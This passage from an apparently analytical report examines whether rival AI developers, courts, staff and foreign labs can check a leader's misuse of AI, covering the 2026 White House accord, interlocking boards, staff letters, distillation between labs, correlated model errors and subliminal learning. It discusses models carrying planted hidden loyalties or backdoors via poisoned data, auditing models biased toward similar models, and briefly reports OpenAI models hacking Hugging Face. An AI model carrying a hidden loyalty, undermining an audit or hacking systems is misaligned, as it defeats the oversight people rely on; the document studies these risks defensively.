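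The government's authority over new models has a much weaker legal basis. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the strongest models after the skill of Anthropic's Mythos at finding security flaws alarmed officials. The White House had no specific authority to block a release and no fixed threshold for doing so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have ignored its request, though this would have harmed their relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing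 regime". In August the leading developers met officials at the White House to clear up the confusion, but the government kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller laboratories.

Informal pressure is harder to challenge in court than a formal order. Judge Lin could throw out Hegseth's order against Anthropic, but a developer that delays a model after a phone call has no order to contest. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Trump's June executive order on AI, which it regards as another case of government by broad executive discretion.

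The power to punish has also become better organised. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, prosecutors should notify it on request before they open an investigation or seek charges. The task force is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump put Clayton in charge of that body. The task force's stated purpose is to stop criminals and foreign states from misusing AI, and there is no evidence that anyone has used it against a critic, but it would make selective prosecution easier to arrange.

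However, US courts can block a president's orders, and Congress can investigate companies that obey them. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an opinionated news item, suggests that the new Democratic majorities may look into what AI companies did to please Trump. That possibility gives executives a reason to keep their distance from him. Chinese developers have far less of this protection because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

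An invented example shows how much depends on the courts. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they would block a presidential order to keep quiet, and that each of five American developers has the 30% chance of exposing an abuse used earlier. If the courts don't block the order, no American developer speaks. The chance that at least one developer speaks is 0.6 × 83%, or about 50%. A sixth American developer raises it to 53%, and no number of them could raise it above 60%. Adding one foreign developer that the order can't reach, with the same 30% chance, to the original five raises it to 65%. Even if distrust halves the foreign developer's chance of being heard, the total is 57%, so adding a developer under a second government helps more than adding a sixth American one.

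### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of all five American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The sixth signatory was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the others. The heads of Microsoft and AMD, the founder of Amazon and two Palantir executives attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

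The text is one page long and has no legal force. Under it, each company should have internal controls over its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the process. The controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems on their own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing.

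Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investment, doubts that the rivals have agreed to much joint restraint. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he objects to unenforceable wording such as "believe" and "should". The companies said they "will" do only one thing, which is to meet regularly to set standards. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* points out that they did not promise to slow down, although Amodei had called for that two weeks earlier and Altman had agreed. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, adds that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight.

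The commitments became somewhat firmer on 3 December, when the signatories met members of the administration's task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will also "aim" to meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

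Others fear that joint restraint would shut out newcomers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that Amodei's proposal to slow development would do this, because large companies can afford the cost of regulation and small ones can't. AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* applies the argument to the accord. It says every signatory already runs something like the four layers, and the accord mentions that lawmakers might one day make them compulsory. If they did, the signatories would have drafted rules that they already follow and that smaller competitors would have to pay to meet. For now the cost to anyone is close to nothing, so the worry is about future law.

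Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, interprets the accord as the companies aligning themselves with one government. He argues that self-regulation, which had been the companies' own strategy, has become state policy, while governments in the Global South look on without a role. No public authority receives the auditors' reports, and no foreign company or government took part.

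Görgen's reading matters more for the jurisdiction test, though the accord gives the president no new legal power. The accord could help against a company head, since an outside auditor might find a hidden loyalty, but the auditor reports to the company's board, which the company head may control. It does nothing against a president, and it gives him a regular meeting with every American developer he would need to win over. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up its own regulatory body. Such a body would be less dangerous if its members could publish findings without the government's consent.

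The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, when its chairman joined the signatories for lunch at the White House. The commission disclosed the investigation the next day. A company under investigation has reason to stay on good terms with the president even if it dislikes his plans.

### Fewer developers, closer to the state

In its note on a single Western project, Forethought expects AI developers to work closely with the US government however many there are, and more closely the fewer there are. A merged project would gain resources unrelated to AI, such as money, land and intelligence, and each side would be less able to act without the other.

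The September signing is some evidence that five developers are already few enough for one administration to deal with personally. Merging them would still give a president more control. He now has to win over five leaders, most of whom he can't dismiss, whereas the head of a single national project would probably be his appointee.

Forethought disagrees that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs push towards fewer projects, but if revenue is more than twice the cost, there is room for at least two. A government can also protect its security interests without a merger, through contracts and partnerships. To keep the leader from pulling too far ahead, Forethought suggests requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one. This would limit how far any rival could fall behind, provided the government was willing to enforce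 it.

A crisis could override these arguments. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* finds both governments increasing their oversight. It argues that whether either takes full control depends on how dangerous AI seems to them and whether it advances suddenly. Forethought, in its note on world government, expects that if a private company were first to build artificial general intelligence, its government would step in anyway, hastily and without allies.

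### What a foreign developer could do

If a president commanded every American developer, only foreign developers could still check him. They could supply his opponents over the internet, at least until he blocked the service. They could also publish a model's weights, which he couldn't recall. An opponent who had downloaded Zhipu's open model GLM-5.3 could keep running it on their own computers whatever Washington or Beijing decided later. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, and the same skill could help a court or newspaper find the holes in its software before the president's systems did.

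Open weights also help a president whom every American developer has refused. He could download a Chinese model and have engineers remove its refusals. If the model is good enough for the job, the chance that every supplier refuses falls to zero.

Foreign developers are probably better at stopping a usurper from dominating the world than at freeing his own citizens. If a Chinese developer is seven months behind and Beijing needs two more months to put its model to military use, a president who needs a year to disarm China will fail, but his rule at home might survive. Stalin ruled until he died, even though the United States was richer than the Soviet Union throughout his rule and had nuclear weapons first.

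States without a frontier developer may have more influence over Washington than states with one. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists threats that allies could make if the United States tried to build AGI alone. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could withhold chipmaking equipment or other parts of the supply chain, or supply China instead. They could close their markets to American AI, or fund a joint competitor, as European countries did when they founded Airbus to challenge Boeing. Allies could make the same threats against a president who had abolished elections.

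### What limits foreign developers

A foreign developer answers to its own government. The four Chinese developers could help an American opposition only if Beijing allowed it, so for this purpose they count as one developer. Beijing might prefer to make a deal with the usurper. The same problem limits American developers' ability to check foreign dictators, as June's temporary export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

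Control over chips also reaches across borders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty under which countries could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This might prevent reckless training, but whoever controlled the treaty could also use it to deny chips to foreign developers that might act as a check.

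People may not believe a foreign accusation even when it is true. If Alibaba announced that the American army's software obeyed the president personally, many Americans would assume that Beijing had made up the story, and the president could call anyone who repeated it a foreign agent. The company would be more convincing if it published the exact input that triggers the disloyal behaviour, so that American engineers could try it themselves.

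Rivalry between states also gives a leader a reason to demand loyalty at home. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports Trump saying at the signing that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down calls for cooperation. A developer that criticises the president during such a contest can look as if it is helping the enemy. The foreign competitor that might check him therefore makes it easier for him to silence domestic developers.

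### One project for several countries

Some proposals would replace rival developers with a single project that several governments control. Belfield suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would begin with a pilot. If the pilot succeeded, the partners would expand it, merge the remaining projects into it, and then seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that the partnership could be safer, more legitimate and harder to misuse than projects led by technology companies or a single state.

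Forethought's more detailed version borrows from Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded to run communications satellites together. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, leaving only one frontier developer among them.

Votes within the project would have to provide the check on power that outside competitors would otherwise provide. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or whose instructions it must put first, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. The other eight founders would together hold only 15% of the votes, too few to block a major decision by voting share, but any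 four founders could block one by withholding agreement.

The argument for this design is that each member would fear domination by the others and so insist on safeguards. One government might turn authoritarian, but several are less likely to do so at once. But a coalition would have more military power than any one country and might control the whole chip supply chain, as Forethought concedes in its note on world government. That would make it harder for outsiders to threaten the project. The design strengthens checks inside the coalition and weakens those outside it, so it is worthwhile only if members' votes still control the project once it is powerful.

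The note's author later became less sure that such a project is desirable, partly because he now thinks a software explosion would probably be milder. He also expects resistance to one of its strongest safeguards, switches that would let the leaders of every founding country shut down the data centres. If Washington refused the switches, he suggests, each founding country could own a fixed share of the chips and keep the ability to destroy that share. The allies could then shrink the project in an emergency, but an American president would still have the American chips.

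## Test how far rivals share staff, directors and beliefs

Two developers can fail together without any government ordering it, because the same person sits on both boards or because their leaders think alike. But ties between companies can also help, since employees who know each other find it easier to resist together.

### One person on two boards

A director hears a company's plans before outsiders do. If a rival's engineers found a hidden loyalty in the controller's model, a friend of the controller on the rival's board could warn him in time to remove the evidence, or could argue for delay.

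US law forbids most such links between competitors. *21st Century Section 8 Enforcement* (Holian, Rocco and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, argued for a ban on the ground that "No man can serve two masters". Congress enacted the ban in 1914 as section 8 of the Clayton Act. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, nobody may be a director or officer of two competing corporations if each has more than $10 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits. That threshold rises with the size of the economy.

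The ban has gaps that matter for AI. Two companies may share a director if competing products bring in less than 2% of either company's sales. A hypothetical conglomerate with $400 billion in sales, $6 billion of them from AI, could therefore share a director with a developer that sells only AI, because $6 billion is 1.5% of the conglomerate's sales. A director who was eligible when appointed may stay for a year after a change in either company's business makes the link illegal, which is longer than the six-month plot in the earlier example. The text mentions only directors and officers, not observers, who attend board meetings without a vote.

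The European Union has no such ban, according to Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle* (2023). Several lawyers writing there also describe a more aggressive approach by the US agencies.

OpenAI has had both kinds of link, a shared director and a board observer. Reid Hoffman, an investor, left its board in March 2023 because of possible conflicts with his other AI investments. He was also a director of Microsoft and had co-founded Inflection, another AI company. Microsoft gained an observer's seat at OpenAI in November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. Apple had been expected to get a similar seat but didn't take one. Each link ended without a court ruling, so these episodes don't settle how section 8 applies to observers.

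### Where the founders came from

Much of the American industry descends from OpenAI. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI before he founded xAI, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, joined from OpenAI in 2025. Google DeepMind has a separate origin, though several of OpenAI's first researchers came from Google. John Schulman helped found OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024, and by July 2026 was chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief.

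The Chinese developers are less closely related to the American ones. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University and DeepSeek out of a hedge fund, although Moonshot's founder did research at Google and Facebook as a student.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, reported in its 2025 study of technology workers that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic was growing quickly, which accounts for some of this, and the figures are more than a year old.

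Companies with a common past can still be hostile to each other. After OpenAI took the Pentagon contract that Anthropic had refused, Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Former employees of a rival may also be better than strangers at finding flaws in its model, because they know how its engineers work. The greater danger is that people who trained together and read the same research will miss the same things.

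### Thinking alike helps refusal and harms exposure

American executives share the belief that the United States must stay ahead of China. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that even Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, accepts that the need to stay ahead limits how far democracies can slow it. If a president presented an abuse as necessary to win that race, all five American companies might accept it without talking to one another.

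The effect depends on the task. The table uses the earlier invented probabilities for five developers, each 80% likely to refuse and 30% likely to expose an abuse. In the middle row, the five have a 50% chance of all making the same choice and a 50% chance of each deciding independently.

| How the five decide | All refuse | At least one exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 33% | 83% |
| Alike half the time | 56% | 57% |
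| Always alike | 80% | 30% |

Shared convictions make developers more likely to unite in refusing to supply a president, because one developer's refusal predicts the others'. But they also make rivals less likely to expose a company head's secret, because if one developer sees nothing wrong, the rest probably won't either.

### When staff act together

The largest staff revolt at an AI developer was in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on the 17th, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter by the end of the following Monday. They threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him. In the letter, which Personnel Today quotes, they said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.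 Altman was chief executive again within two weeks of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The threat worked because another company was ready to hire them all. If OpenAI had been the only employer for people with their skills, they would have had much less bargaining power. But they used that power to defeat a board whose job was to oversee the chief executive. If a chief executive really were abusing his power, the same loyalty would protect him.

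In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to refuse the Pentagon the same uses of AI that Anthropic was refusing. The letter said the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). A company that expects its rivals to accept the Pentagon's terms has little reason to refuse them, because it would lose the contract and prevent nothing. Knowing that a rival's staff object too makes refusal look less futile. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, verified the signatures but let people sign anonymously.

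Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees eventually signed, according to Nolan. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that a separate coalition of unions and other groups at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft wanted those companies to refuse as well, even where the contract belonged to a developer they had invested in. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned.

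Neither company refused the Pentagon, but the pressure probably helped improve OpenAI's terms. Altman told staff that the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Nolan (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the new wording on surveillance a significant improvement but said it did nothing about autonomous weapons. Customers were also protesting, and sent Claude to the top of Apple's App Store, so it is hard to say how much the staff achieved by themselves.

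Google's staff achieved less when more than 600 of them, many from DeepMind, wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai in April to oppose classified work. They warned that AI systems "can centralize power", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed its Pentagon contract the same day and agreed to adjust its models' safety filters at the government's request, The Decoder reports.

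A similar protest worked in 2018. After thousands signed a petition and several resigned, Google chose not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, so one company's refusal achieved little. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven says protest has become harder because layoffs have weakened staff, companies think AI may replace engineers, and Google closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that people had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher added that some colleagues didn't know about the 2026 contract.

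### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the main American developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, should that become necessary, but didn't ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, links the statement to alarm after OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face weeks earlier.

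The copy of the list that akrolsmir made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic supplied 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi quotes an estimate, based on signature counts and LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. He also notes that xAI was missing.

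Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it. It is therefore better evidence that senior people at rival companies hold similar views than that staff can restrain their leaders. Those views may be right, and shared alarm may be what makes a coordinated slowdown possible. But people who agree this quickly could also agree on something harmful.

The direct result so far is small, and the White House accord two months later contained no promise to slow down.

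### When fewer people have to agree

Staff can restrain a leader because he needs their work and any of them might reveal what he is doing. AI weakens both restraints. The obedient AI research staff in Forethought's hidden-loyalty scenario could come about without anyone plotting it. A company might replace its senior engineers with AI trained to follow any legal instruction, and managers might reject further ethical limits because those limits would hurt productivity.

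A plot is easier to keep secret when it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 50 engineers and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance falls to about 23%. The threat to resign weakens as well. In 2023 OpenAI's board faced the loss of almost everyone who could build its models, but a company whose AI could keep building its models would have less to fear from a walkout.

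Developers already use AI for some of the work their staff used to do. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) put Claude's share of the code merged into the company's own software at over 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't mean that four-fifths of the staff have become unnecessary, because people still set priorities and can refuse to take part in a project. The number of people who must cooperate with a secret project matters more than the share of code, but no company publishes that number.

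AI could restore some of the lost protection if developers trained it to refuse such orders. Forethought recommends that systems used in AI research refuse to plant hidden loyalties or help anyone bypass security. Such training helps only if the company's head can't secretly retrain the systems.

### What to look up

Outsiders can check some of these links in public records, though contracts and internal complaints are harder to see. The thresholds in the table are judgements.

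| Indicator | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directors, officers or observers | Company filings and announcements | Anyone who serves at both companies |
| Leaders from one rival | Career histories of directors and of executives who could approve publication | More than half came from the controller's company |
| Freedom to leave | Notice periods, non-compete clauses, shares lost on resignation | Leaving costs more than most staff can bear |
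| Freedom to speak | Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, treatment of past critics | Staff can't report a danger even to a regulator |
| Effect of objections | Published decision records, if any | No objection has ever changed a decision |

Two developers with a shared director or observer should count as one for exposure, unless that person is kept out of the relevant discussions. Developers with a common past or shared belief should still count separately, but with a lower estimated chance that one will act when the other doesn't. Where a developer's leaders left the rival after a quarrel, as Anthropic's did, even a high share of people from that rival may be harmless.

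In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They asked companies not to punish critics, to drop non-disparagement agreements, to allow open criticism and to provide an anonymous channel to the public and regulators, Engadget reports. These requests can serve as a checklist for any developer.

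Employees can be free to criticize a decision without being able to change it. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, publicly called Google's Pentagon deal "shameful" while still working there, but the contract stood. In September Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest asking who inside a company can stop a decision, and how many decisions changed after someone objected. They also want employees to be protected like Toyota factory workers, who can pull a cord to halt the production line without being punished.

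## Test how far rivals' models share ancestry and errors

Employees who are free to speak can report only what they notice, and they increasingly rely on AI to spot problems. An engineer who suspected a hidden loyalty in a rival's model would probably have her own company's model read thousands of the rival's answers. If the two models descend from the same source, hers may overlook the same things or have inherited the same loyalty. A model's lineage consists of the suppliers, weights, training data and other models' outputs that went into it.

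### How models become related

A developer can start from another organisation's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and train them further, which carries over nearly everything in the original. It can also distil a rival's model by training its own model on the rival model's answers. Developers that do neither still train on much of the same public internet data, and they may hire the same contractors to write training examples, grade answers or test finished models.

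The table gives a judgement of what each link could pass on, based on the evidence in the rest of this section.

| Link | Blind spots | Biases and habits | A planted loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone planted it before the weights were shared |
| Distillation | Some | Some | Possible, but nobody has shown it for a complex loyalty |
| Overlapping public data | Yes | Yes | Hard to plant reliably |
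| Shared contractors | Yes, if they test for the same things | Yes, through the graders' preferences | Possible, through the examples they supply |

The last column follows *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against backdoors and secret loyalties, which identifies poisoned training data as the main way to introduce them. Someone who plants text on the web cannot control whether a developer's filters remove it, and it is unclear whether such text could produce a sophisticated loyalty. The examples developers later use to shape a model's behaviour probably get less vetting, so a contractor that supplies them to several developers is a more worrying common source than the web. Contractors that run tests matter too, because one was involved in 2026 incidents at more than one developer.

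### Who has trained on whose answers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). They mostly tried to copy Claude's skill at programming, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also asked for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. A developer that distills a rival's model can thus choose which of its habits to copy and which to replace.

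Three US security agencies widened the accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names all four Chinese developers in this report's list, plus MiniMax and StepFun. It alleges, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and that Zhipu took billions of tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-5.5. The agencies have a stake in the contest with China, and some of their details are doubtful. They list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after R1, so it could only have influenced later versions.

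American developers also do this to each other. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok and said the practice was common (Techlusive, *Elon Musk reveals xAI relied on OpenAI models “partly” to train Grok*, 2026). With xAI, five of the nine developers have allegedly or admittedly drawn on a rival's model.

The link that distillation creates between rivals' models may be weakening. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims, on early evidence, that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. The security agencies also advise developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the copied data is less useful. This defence creates a different problem, because a company that can quietly spoil a rival's training data might also be able to insert material of its own choosing.

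### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Developers whose models share no ancestry can still make the same mistakes. Engineers met this problem decades ago, when some hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. If the versions failed independently, two or more would rarely fail on the same input.

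Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

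Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same case in about 127 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about a hundred standard deviations above the expected number. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

The common faults turned up in programs from both universities, so shared teachers don't explain them. The students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do.

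Advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused these critics of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had cautioned that the programs were short, that most of the students had little professional experience, and that the result might not hold for other problems. They also thought that using more versions might still give the required reliability. A later analysis of the same programs by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce shared failures.

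Looking for a hidden loyalty is harder than reading radar data, and if part of the search is especially hard, several honest, separate teams could all fail at that part.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Corrigan argued in a study for CSET that competition among developers would prevent a "digital monoculture" in American AI. That depends on whether different companies' models differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models only on questions both got wrong, because good models naturally agree when they are right.

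On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Having the same developer or the same architecture raised this agreement by 7 or 8 percentage points on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

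A Google model and a model sold by the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Outsiders can therefore use shared errors to spot possible shared ancestry that nobody has announced.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer instead picked one of the available language models at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. Similarly, if auditors chose their models this way, many more hidden flaws would get past every auditor than the number of auditors suggests.

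The most recent evidence points the same way. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and Grok, on ten sets of questions. To predict which pairs would fail together without seeing inside either model, they asked each model open-ended questions and compressed the answers with ordinary file-compression software. If two models' answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, the answers share patterns. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. The link is modest, but it held on all ten sets after they allowed for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance, so choosing dissimilar models reduces shared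 errors but doesn't eliminate them.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors (1 would be a perfect correlation). The answers to some questions may have leaked into the training data, which would inflate these figures. Other possible causes given in the paper are overlapping data, similar architectures, and similar training on human ratings of the models' answers.

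### When one model judges another

A developer that audits a rival with its own model is using one model to judge another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity affects the verdict. They first needed a measure of similarity that high scores alone couldn't inflate. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The measure they built on divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess:

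similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If those two models actually matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take the models' confidence into account.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, so the bias extends beyond a company's own models.

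Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, mistakes became more alike as ability rose, even though they compared only models from different developers. If that continues, AI audits will become less independent as people come to depend on them more. They note that they found a correlation but didn't prove that similarity causes the bias, and that they measured similarity using multiple-choice questions.

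### Can a hidden trait pass from model to model?

A shared blind spot would make a rival's audit less useful, but an inherited loyalty could lead the auditing model to undermine the audit. The best-known evidence that traits can spread unseen comes from a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" copy of the model on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, though the answers it was trained on contained only numbers.

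Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when they started from separate random weights. They argue that training a student on a teacher's outputs moves its weights towards the teacher's. If both started from the same weights, this also changes parts of the student unrelated to numbers.

Researchers in 2026 disagreed about how robust this effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instruction that preceded each conversation. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when that instruction matched the one used in training and in 13% when testers left it out, compared with 9% before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*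 (2026) reports that animal preferences did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo, another family of models, in either direction.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect without LoRA and between unrelated models, but it was much weaker. They compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more than every control did, and the typical increase in those cases.

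| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

These are very small models, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed frontier models and distillation between different models to future work. Training on numbers may also be the wrong test for distillers, who train on ordinary text. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences crossed from one model family to another through text that researchers had filtered to remove those preferences. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier experiments also transferred backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered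 by a particular input.

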